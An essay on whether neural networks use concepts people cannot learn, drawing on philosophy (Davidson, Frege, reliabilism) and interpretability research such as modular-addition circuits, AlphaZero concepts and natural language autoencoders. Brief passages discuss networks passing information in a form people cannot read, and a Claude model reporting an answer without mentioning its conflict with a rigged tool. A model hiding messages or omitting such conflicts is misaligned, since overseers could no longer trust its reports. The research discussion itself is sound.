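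Davidson could accept the example of the sorted objects. He allows that one language may have predicates with no equivalent in another if both languages are about the same objects and most of the rest can be translated. "Gloobish" meets this condition, since people already know about the patients, the birds and the weather. His argument does count against the example of the map that nobody could recognise as a map.

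The reply about beliefs and desires creates a problem for Cappelen and Dever, because it removes the usual grounds for saying that an output means anything. They imagine the owner of a pet rock who insists that the rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, the owner replies that rocks have their own way of meaning things, which depends on where their quartz crystals are. The owner is obviously wrong, but anyone who believes in alien content needs to explain why.

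Cappelen and Dever's explanation is that meanings serve purposes, such as helping us judge whether an action or a change of mind was reasonable. For instance, we can judge how well a network guides the economy, and treating its outputs as meaningful may help us do so. Nothing about a rock needs to be treated as meaningful. But the explanation works only for systems that resemble people in some important way. Cappelen and Dever eventually describe AI systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because networks already make familiar distinctions, such as between malignant and benign tumours.

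Davidson was writing about speakers, whom an interpreter can only watch and listen to. Researchers can also look inside a network and change its numbers, so they might find evidence of a distinction that they can't translate. His argument is still a problem for the strong reading of Weinberger's claim. Anyone who says that a network has a justification that is alien in kind needs grounds for calling it a justification, and there would be none if people could make no sense of it at all.

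### Alien concepts without alien logic

A thinker can use different concepts and still follow the same logic. In 1893 the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. Everyone makes logical mistakes, but these beings might reject on principle the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Some of Frege's contemporaries thought that the laws of logic merely describe how human minds work, so they would have had to say that the beings had their own laws, which were correct for them. Frege called the beings' condition a "hitherto unknown kind of madness" because he thought that the laws of logic tell every thinker how to think correctly.

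Philosophers still disagree about whether such beings would be thinking badly or not thinking at all. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, traces a similar disagreement back to theology. Thomas Aquinas held that God's inability to bring about a contradiction doesn't limit God's power, because a contradiction isn't something anybody could bring about. Descartes thought that God could have made contradictions true, and that the only reason people can't conceive of this is the kind of mind God gave them. He said we can know such a thing without grasping it, just as we can touch a mountain but not put our arms around it. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to be able to think about both sides of it.

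Someone who thinks that illogical thought is impossible can still accept that a machine might have concepts that people lack, because untranslatable concepts can obey the laws of logic. Suppose a network classifies some patients as "gloobish", a word that people can't translate. Whatever the word means, a patient can't be both gloobish and not gloobish. If all gloobish patients die young, and this patient is gloobish, then this patient will die young, and people can see that this follows without understanding the word. If the network called the same patient both gloobish and not gloobish, we would conclude that it was unreliable, not that it had discovered a new logic.

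### An argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues use mathematics to show how far the possible distinctions inside a model outrun what people can describe. They call the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses M. H is the set of those that people can adequately relate to human concepts, and X is the set of all the others. Every distinction in M therefore belongs to either H or X, and none belongs to both:

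M = H ∪ X, where H ∩ X = ∅

This follows from how they define the sets, so it doesn't show that X contains anything. The counting argument then compares possible distinctions with possible descriptions:

1. At a given point in its calculation, a model is in an internal state, which consists of a list of numbers.
2. Any set of these states counts as a property, such as the set of all states in which a certain neuron's output is above 0.5. If there were only three states, there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties, because each state could be in or out.
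3. A description is a finite string of symbols. We could put all possible descriptions in order, with shorter ones first, and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mathematicians call such a collection countable.
4. If the numbers inside a model can take any value on a continuous scale, the model has infinitely many possible states.
5. Georg Cantor proved that the properties of infinitely many states are uncountable, which means that no numbered list can include them all.
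6. So some properties have no description.

Cantor's method starts with an infinite series of different states and a numbered list of the properties that have descriptions. It defines a new property that includes the first state exactly when property 1 leaves it out, the second state exactly when property 2 leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so it can't be on the list.

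Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states. If there are N states, there are 2^N properties, and each can in principle be described by listing the states that have it. But the list may be too long to write out. If each of the 100 neurons in the first layer of the digit reader could only be on or off, the layer would have 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a full list for one property would need a yes or a no for each state. For a real model, then, the argument shows only that most properties have no short description.

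The counting is correct, but much the same argument applies to almost anything. If we treat length as continuous, the mercury in a thermometer can stand at infinitely many heights, so it too has more properties than there are descriptions. The same is true of a brain, yet we don't conclude that thermometers or other people have alien concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the extra properties are arbitrary collections of states that play no part in what the model does. They count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the model's computation. They also accept that only experiments can show whether trained models have representations outside H.

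Another weakness of the argument is that any distinction a model computes already has a finite description, because the model's program and weights are together a finite string of symbols. No digital model could compute a property that has no such description. The argument is also about which properties people can specify, whereas the question is which ones they can understand. For example, "the states in which neuron 57's output is above 0.5" describes a property exactly, but someone could know this description without knowing what the neuron responds to.

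A better reason to take untranslatable concepts seriously is that, as with the digit reader, nothing in training requires a network to use familiar concepts. But one reason to expect a large overlap with human concepts is that language models learn mostly from human writing, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences.

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models, but Pierucci and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how researchers search. Many methods start from a human label, such as "refusal" or "truthfulness", and look for something inside the model that matches it. These methods would miss concepts that humans have no label for. This is a fair warning about the evidence so far, but it gives no positive reason to think that models have such concepts.

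### No concept yet, or no concept ever

"No adequate human concept" might mean that people have no such concept now, or that they never could. Pierucci and colleagues mostly seem to mean the first, weaker claim. They want researchers to work towards partial translation and, where possible, full understanding, rather than declare unfamiliar representations permanently unknowable.

People acquire new concepts all the time. Russian speakers have separate everyday words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can learn the distinction. Nobody before Einstein had relativity theory's concept of simultaneity, but physics students now learn it. Hernández Iglesias argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that Davidson's claim that all languages can be translated into one another doesn't fit how people learn languages or how languages change. A two-year-old, for example, can't express most of what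 her parents say, but she will grow up to speak their language. By the same reasoning, people might be able to learn a network's concept even if it can't be translated into any present-day language.

A justification is alien in kind only if no human could ever learn the concepts it uses. Showing that a concept meets this condition would be very hard, because years of failure to learn it might only mean that it involves too many factors or that researchers haven't yet found the right examples. Ruling out these explanations would require a theory of which concepts humans can learn, and neither Pierucci and colleagues nor Cappelen and Dever offer one.

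"Adequate" is also vague. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature inside a model that becomes active for all of the following:

- a deceptive promise;
- a deceptive cadence in music, where the chords seem about to come to rest but move somewhere else;
- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies;
- a late step that changes the result of a computer program;
- a picture in which the most noticeable object turns out to be part of the background.

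Most people would say all five involve an overturned expectation. Pierucci and colleagues suggest the feature might track something more precise, which this phrase only approximates.

Researchers could test the phrase by looking for overturned expectations that don't activate the feature. If the feature never responded to jokes, they could add an exception for jokes and test again. They might soon reach a phrase that predicted almost perfectly when the feature activated, in which case human concepts would be adequate to describe it. Or they might keep adding exceptions until the phrase was no shorter than a list of all the cases. That would be some evidence of an untranslatable concept, but equally good evidence that the feature was a jumble with no single meaning.

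### Finding a concept without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues think that researchers can identify a representation before they can interpret it. Doctors sometimes give a new illness a name and learn to recognise it before they know what causes it, and researchers could similarly label a pattern inside a model and study its effects. They propose looking for patterns that meet three conditions:

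- Researchers can find the same pattern again and again across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing the pattern changes the model's later calculations or its behaviour.
- The available ways of interpreting the pattern give weak or conflicting results, although the pattern itself is stable.

Suppose researchers find such a pattern in a model that assesses loan applications. The model rejects more applicants when they strengthen the pattern and fewer when they weaken it. Random changes of the same size have no such effect, and the result holds for applications the researchers didn't use to find the pattern. But three labelling methods produce three different labels, "financial risk", "distance" and "long sentences", and none of them predicts when the pattern will appear. This pattern would be a candidate for an untranslatable concept.

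It would only be a candidate, though, because a pattern with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. The labels might also conflict because the pattern combines several ordinary concepts. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that single neurons often carry information about more than one thing, because networks spread each concept over many neurons and the concepts overlap.

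Pierucci and colleagues don't report finding any untranslatable concepts. All their examples are hypothetical, and some are weak. One is an "echoid", a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. They say people could describe it completely, which by their own definition would put it in H and not X. They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. If a model represents each as a list of numbers, we can average the lists, but we can do that with any two lists of the same length. They agree that the midpoint matters only if the model uses it in some stable way.

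Millière and Buckner describe three requirements that philosophers commonly set for a pattern in a network to represent a feature of the world. The pattern must carry information about the feature, it must affect the network's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the network to get the feature wrong. Carrying information isn't enough. If you threw letter-shaped blocks spelling a word into a pond, someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond wouldn't represent the word. A pattern could meet all three requirements and still not be a concept.

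When nobody can interpret a pattern, it is hard to say which of its responses are mistakes. If we knew that it stood for dogs, we could say that it was mistaken when it responded to a wolf. The lifespan network helps somewhat, because it predicts that gloobish things shorten lives. If it marks something as gloobish and nobody's life gets shorter, something has gone wrong, but the fault might lie in another part of the network. Until researchers can tell where the fault lies, they have good evidence that the pattern causes the network's answers, but much weaker evidence that it gives a reason for them.

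Millière and Buckner are sceptical of "alien intelligence" as a description of language models. They think the phrase is more useful for systems such as AlphaFold, which may rely on features too complex for people to understand. People agree on what such a system is for, since scientists want to predict and control nature, but it is much less clear what would count as success for a language model. A model may give impressive answers because it has memorised them, as a student might, and that would not be alien. Two models may also give the same answers by very different procedures. They therefore advise against using the phrase for language models until someone has explained what it means and how to test for it by comparing what happens inside different models.

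## What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers have worked out in detail how a few networks calculate their answers. These results help settle whether the grounds for a network's answers are strange, and whether people can learn to follow the strange ones.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The researchers used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The main network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well.

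The method it had learned is easiest to see on an ordinary clock face, where each hour takes up 30° of the circle. To add 9 and 5, we turn each number into an angle, add the angles and take away a full turn:

9 × 30° = 270°

5 × 30° = 150°

270° + 150° = 420°

420° − 360° = 60°, which is 2 o'clock

The network does the same thing on circles with 113 steps. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using rules from school trigonometry, such as

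cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between the total and that answer's angle. The score is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.

A single circle wouldn't work well. If the 113 numbers went round it in order, consecutive numbers would be only 3.2° apart, and an answer wrong by 1 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network instead uses five circles that place consecutive numbers further apart. On one of them, adding 1 moves 14 of the 113 steps round the circle, or about 45°, which separates consecutive numbers well. But numbers that differ by 8 land almost on top of each other, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. The other circles, where adding 1 moves 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, help tell those numbers apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and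 an answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

The researchers' first clue, which they called surprising, was that activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A formula based on the five circles accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To test the explanation, they removed the five frequencies (the mathematical name for the step sizes) from the calculation, and the network did no better than chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

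Anyone who knows this method can see why the answers are right. Turning a dial by one amount and then another is the same as turning it by the total, and a full turn changes nothing. Someone who had only checked every multiplication would have missed this reason. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up, describes the method as "completely understandable". It uses ordinary trigonometry, though nobody teaches children to add this way.

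Early in training, the same network had no such reason in it. It had mostly memorised its examples, so its weights would have looked something like the telephone directory described earlier. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, which training later removed.

Other networks do modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism, and that some simple networks use every available frequency, which would be 56 for the numbers up to 112. It proposes that a single abstract method underlies these different mechanisms.

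Multiplication looked harder to explain. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the trouble was that researchers had analysed these networks with a mathematical tool suited to addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, a simple pattern appeared. The network turns multiplication into addition by using powers of a single number, as a slide rule does. For example, modulo 7:

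2 = 3², because 9 is 2 more than 7

6 = 3³, because 27 is 6 more than 21

2 × 6 = 3²⁺³ = 3⁵ = 5, because 243 is 5 more than 238

Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 12 is 5 more than 7. The researchers' first analysis described the network's method using the wrong branch of mathematics, and someone who had stopped there might have decided that the method was alien.

### How larger models do arithmetic

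These networks were tiny and did only arithmetic. Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, yet some use a similar method. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an openly available language model, represents each number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. If the spring makes one turn for every ten numbers, a point's position around the coil gives the number's last digit, and its distance along the spring gives the number's rough size. To add two numbers, layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine the two numbers' helices into a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Two other language models also represented the sum as a helix.

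A spring like this would carry the same information as the two paths in the Claude model that added 36 and 59. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar behind an odd mistake by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Internal patterns for numbers ending in 91 were active while it processed the question, before the tool ran. The model had already worked out the answer, and this outweighed the tool's result.

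Rotation also appears in other kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures in place of numbers, and found the same waves and rules of trigonometry inside it.

All these methods are unusual, but they use ideas people already had, such as angles, last digits and rough sizes. But we would most expect this in arithmetic, because mathematicians have spent centuries developing ways to describe what can be done with numbers, and researchers can check every answer. There is no comparable theory of what makes a picture look like a dog.

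### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, yet make a classifier mislabel it. The obvious explanation is that the classifier has a flaw. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggested that the alterations often work by changing patterns that people can't see but that really do help to predict what is in a picture. They tested this as follows:

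1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs.
2. Take a photograph of a dog, say, and choose a different label for it, such as "cat".
3. Alter the photograph very slightly, so that the classifier labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
4. Put the altered photograph into a new training set with the label "cat".
5. Do the same with the other photographs, then train a second classifier on the new set.
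6. Test the second classifier on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the new training set look wrong. In one version, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. In another, they followed a fixed rule, which might label every dog a cat and every cat a ship. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and from part of a larger collection called ImageNet.

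| What the classifier trained on | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most striking because the visible content of the photographs there was misleading. A classifier that learned to call everything that looks like a dog a cat would get every dog wrong. The second classifier must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

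Ilyas and colleagues point out that nothing in training makes ears or a tail more natural to a classifier than any other equally useful pattern. They conclude that as long as models rely on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of their outputs can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Critics objected that the wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correct ones, so what it had learned might have leaked into the new training set. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team accepted this, but replied that the information could have leaked only through the invisible patterns. They added that the critics' experiments had helped them refine their understanding.

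Later work gives more reason to doubt that the patterns capture much about dogs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a truly informative pattern should be useful however a network is trained. They built some training sets around visible patterns and others around invisible ones, and tried four training methods on each, including one that taught networks to fill in missing patches of a picture without using labels. They compared each network's accuracy with what the same method achieved on ordinary photographs, so that a score of 1 would mean equally good. On CIFAR-10, the visible patterns scored at least 0.791 with every method, but the invisible ones scored as low as 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

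Researchers also still disagree about why invisible changes fool classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. A slight change to a picture could then disturb many concepts at once. In very small networks, they found that the amount of superposition and how easily the network could be fooled each affected the other. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only one direction, and found that training the network to resist such changes affected superposition. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that altered pictures fool classifiers in at least two ways. Some use patterns that really are predictive, while others exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

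The 2019 experiment remains good evidence that classifiers can use patterns that people don't notice, but it is much weaker evidence that the patterns are alien in kind. People use instruments to study ultraviolet light, which they can't see, and software can likewise magnify these patterns until they are visible. The magnified patterns look like noise, but nobody has shown that a person with unlimited time couldn't work out what the ones for "dog" have in common.

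Researchers also don't know what the patterns are evidence of. A pattern may be predictive only because of how a signal reaches us. When a train passes, the pitch of its horn seems to drop, though the horn is still making the same sound. A listener who understands this can use the drop to judge the train's speed, but one who doesn't may think the horn itself has changed. Until researchers know where the invisible patterns come from, the only reason to trust the patterns is that they have worked before.

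### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

If a network uses ideas that people lack, people may still be able to learn them. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

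The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task. They looked inside AlphaZero for patterns of activity behind plans several moves long. They kept a pattern only if it contained something that didn't appear when AlphaZero processed games between people, and if they could teach it to another AI system that lacked the concept. They then used each pattern to find chess positions in which the concept mattered.

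The four grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. Next, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's choice and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they attempted new positions that involved the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to 12 puzzles at each stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
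|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 afterwards. In one position, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the sensible square. The pawn's advance left Black's king less well protected, so White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the first bishop move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms what it achieved. The same player found none of the four correct moves for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

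The study is too small to show how well such teaching works. The fourth player's improvement came from a single puzzle. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier positions in the second set. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, which may have hidden some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. On one concept, a grandmaster found the right move before the teaching but missed the right move in a later puzzle.

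Even so, the study is evidence that people can understand some ideas they hadn't thought of. The concepts it describes were mostly new combinations of familiar ones, such as gaining space while restricting the opponent's pieces. AlphaZero combined them in ways that broke the usual rules of good play, and one grandmaster called a plan "not natural". But the players could follow these plans once they saw them. They learned from examples, as the trainee chick sexers did, but they also saw continuations, where they could find ordinary chess reasons for each move.

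The researchers rejected any concept that they couldn't teach to another AI system, so the study provides no evidence about concepts that can't be taught. It also doesn't show whether anyone other than the world's best players could learn the concepts they kept.

### Whether different models come to agree

Another reason for optimism is that different networks may come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one learns from pictures and another from text, because they are all learning the structure of the same world.

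Researchers can test this by checking whether two models represent the same things as similar. Suppose an image model's internal state for a photograph of a violin is most similar to its states for photographs of a cello, a guitar and a bow. If a language model's state for the word "violin" is most similar to its states for "cello", "guitar" and "orchestra", the two models share two of their three nearest neighbours.

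Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that scores like this partly reflect chance, and that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. For example, researchers might compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best result. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the larger models will tend to look more alike even if their representations haven't converged. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, only more modest forms of agreement remained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that they call their view "Aristotelian" because they claim only that models may share local structure that is useful for their tasks.

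*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 204 pairs of models, agreement weakened as the test became stricter about how similar the neighbours had to be. Two models might both put the cello next to the violin, for instance, but at different distances. The tendency for larger models to agree more also became less clear under the stricter tests.

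Even perfect convergence would not show that people can interpret the models. The tests compare how a model's states relate to one another, which doesn't reveal what any state stands for. Similarly, if two strangers sort a hundred unlabelled bottles of wine into the same groups, we know that they agree, but not whether they sorted by grape, age or region. *The Concept of Representation in ML* connects this with a philosophical puzzle called the disjunction problem. If a pattern responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it might stand for dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might stand for dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk and be right every time. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

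Models can also share something that people lack. An image altered to fool one classifier often fools others with different designs. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers having learned similar patterns that are invisible to people. If they are right, the classifiers have converged on the patterns that people find hardest to interpret. To become easier to understand, models would have to converge on concepts that people have or can learn, and comparing models with one another can't establish that they have done so.

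### Turning internal states into words

Two methods from 2026 are designed to express a language model's internal states in ordinary language. The first, the Natural Language Autoencoder, starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy gets the numbers that make up an internal state and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The other gets only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The researchers train the two copies together, rewarding them for reconstructions close to the original. If the second copy can recover the state from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in the state.

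Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average state and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French made little difference, so the two copies did not seem to be relying on a hidden code. The text also helped predict the effects of changing the model. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line was about someone grabbing a carrot. The text mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its line. The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, reconstructed the state from it and used the difference to adjust the model. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

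This is some of the best evidence that ordinary language can capture much of what goes on inside a large model. But even when the score is 0.7, a person who reads the text may understand much less than 70% of the state. The second copy contains a lot of information about how the original model works, so a few words may be enough for it to fill in the rest, just as someone who has seen a film can picture a scene from a short description.

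The text is also unreliable about details, although it was more often right about broad themes. When the model was processing a passage about Korean history, for example, the text included a reference to a historical source that wasn't in the passage. A second language model writes the text and may infer things that were never in the first model's state, so the text has the same problem as a model's stated reasons.

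The descriptions are readable because the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which may have biased the descriptions in unknown ways. In some early experiments without this step, the text turned into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved, so one network can pass information to another in a form that people can't read. The researchers add that a model might be unable to put some information into words. Their method also describes single states and not the procedure that connects them, so it might indicate that a model was thinking of 491 without revealing how the model reached that number.

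The second method is the Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word or part of a word a model can produce, researchers find the internal pattern that, on average across a thousand pieces of text, makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They can then take any internal state and list the words whose patterns are strongest in it.

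In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but partway through it, the lens picked up "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven".

The patterns that the lens finds account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal states at any layer. This figure can't be compared directly with the other method's 0.6 to 0.8, because that method describes a state in whole paragraphs, while the lens uses at most about 25 single words. Still, these patterns have a large effect on what the model reports. When researchers told the model to think of an item, such as a sport, they could change its answer by replacing the pattern for one item with the pattern for another. Swapping only the part of each pattern that the lens can read put the new item among the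 model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern, which is much larger, did this in only 5%.

The lens lists only single words, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are connected. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we have to guess that the model is representing how many legs a spider has. In roughly the first third of the layers, most of the lists make no sense, and neither do some later ones. Anthropic's researchers don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something real that people are failing to recognise.

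The invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of these findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the lens reveals something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations researchers come up with after seeing the results.

### The selection problem

Many methods for studying networks can find only what people already have words for. The Jacobian lens describes every state using the model's own vocabulary, which comes from human writing. Natural Language Autoencoders have to produce readable text. Searches that start from a human label have the same limit, as Pierucci and colleagues warned. Schut and colleagues complain that most research covers only what people and machines have in common. If researchers mostly use such methods, they will mostly find human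 concepts, even if a network contains others.

Suppose a network uses 1,000 concepts and people have words for 300 of them. Researchers test for 200 human concepts and find 180 inside the network. Their success rate is 90%, but they have identified only 18% of the network's concepts. The success rate would be the same if the network used 10,000 concepts.

The problem doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. Nanda and colleagues also started from familiar mathematics, but they then removed everything their explanation left out, and the network still worked. That test would have exposed an important concept they had missed. Researchers can explain particular answers from a language model, but they can't yet remove everything they don't understand from a whole model and still have it work.

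In the reverse experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns that the Jacobian lens can read. The model had trouble with complex reasoning but could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, which means that much of what it does depends on patterns the lens doesn't pick up. Those patterns could include untranslatable concepts, but they certainly include familiar ones. For example, the model used the past tense correctly when it continued a story, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when researchers asked when the story took place. The model also used the number of characters in a line to decide where to end the line, though that number never appeared in the lens.

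## Whether reliability without readable reasons gives knowledge

Researchers can read only part of what happens inside a large network, but anyone who has the right answers can count how often its outputs match them. Externalists, who think that a justification can lie beyond the believer's awareness, can argue that being right often enough is all it takes:

1. A belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs.
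2. Someone who believes the outputs of a network that is usually right is using such a process.
3. A process can mostly produce true beliefs even if nobody can say why it does.
4. So this person's beliefs are justified, and the true ones can be knowledge as long as they aren't true by luck.

If this is right, the justification lies in how often the process succeeds, as with AlphaGo's record of wins, and it isn't alien in kind. The calculation's only role is to make the process reliable, as the expansion of mercury makes a thermometer reliable.

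### Goldman's reliabilism

Philosophers call this view reliabilism. Its best-known form comes from Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", which argues that having good grounds for a belief isn't enough to justify it. Suppose Arthur knows that the last train left at ten and that it is now eleven, so it follows that he has missed it. If he believes he has missed it only because he wants to stay at the party, his belief isn't justified, because the good grounds didn't produce it.

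A justified belief needs the right sort of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman thought the right causes have reliability in common. Seeing, remembering and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often don't. He didn't say exactly how often a process has to be right, but it must be well over half the time. Reasoning can justify a conclusion only if the beliefs it starts from are also justified, so correct arithmetic on invented figures doesn't justify the result.

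Reliabilism easily handles some cases that trouble internalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes someone who read a fact in a good source years ago and has forgotten where. If asked how she knows it, she can only say "I just do", yet her belief seems justified if her memory is good. Reliabilists can also say that the chick sexers' beliefs are justified if their judgments are reliable.

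Reliability is better understood as a tendency than as a track record. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, surgery gives perfect sight to a man who has been blind from birth. He sees a realistic stuffed cat, hears a meow, believes that the cat is real and dies of fright. The only belief his sight gave him was false, but that doesn't make his sight unreliable. Similarly, a network's test results are evidence of its reliability, but they can mislead if the tests were few or unusual.

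### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he has it or about whether such powers exist. One day the power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought that this belief isn't justified, because Norman himself has no reason to think it is true.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp (1990) is closer to the case of a network. Surgeons secretly implant an accurate thermometer in his head and connect it to his brain. He forms true beliefs about the temperature all day without knowing why. Many people hesitate to say he knows the temperature.

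Goldman's 1979 paper already contained a partial answer, which was to require that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have changed the belief. A clairvoyant who had read good scientific evidence against clairvoyance would fail this test, but Norman has read none. In 1988 Goldman distinguished strong from weak justification. A belief is strongly justified if the process that produced it is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community thinks the process is reliable and the believer has no reason to disagree. Norman and Truetemp have only strong justification, while someone who trusts horoscopes in a village where everybody does has only weak justification.

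Goldman later suggested that people carry mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that they reject Norman's belief because clairvoyance resembles methods on the bad list. This may well explain their reaction, but it doesn't show that they are right. Most people in 1950 would have had nothing like a neural network on either list, and that is little evidence about whether networks can justify beliefs.

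Some externalists accept that Truetemp knows the temperature. Their position is consistent, but it is hard to believe that he knows it when he would be just as confident if the surgeons had installed a faulty thermometer. The cases give good reason to doubt that reliability alone is enough for knowledge. But neither man has any idea where his beliefs come from, whereas someone who reads a network's output on a screen knows its source and can find out how often the network has been right.

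### What a track record adds

Suppose Truetemp buys an ordinary thermometer. For a month he writes down his hunches before looking at it, and 290 out of 300 are within a degree of its reading. He can now justify his belief that it is 20 degrees outside by saying that his hunches about temperature are nearly always right. This reason concerns the source of the belief rather than the weather, just as a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert concern the expert rather than the subject.

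Internalists can accept this reason, because Truetemp is aware of it. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, similarly argues that an accurate network's output is evidence that the output is true, so believing it seems to fit the evidence of someone who has no contrary evidence. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about people who use a reliable network without any information about it. When a user has seen the network's good record, both can call her belief justified, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

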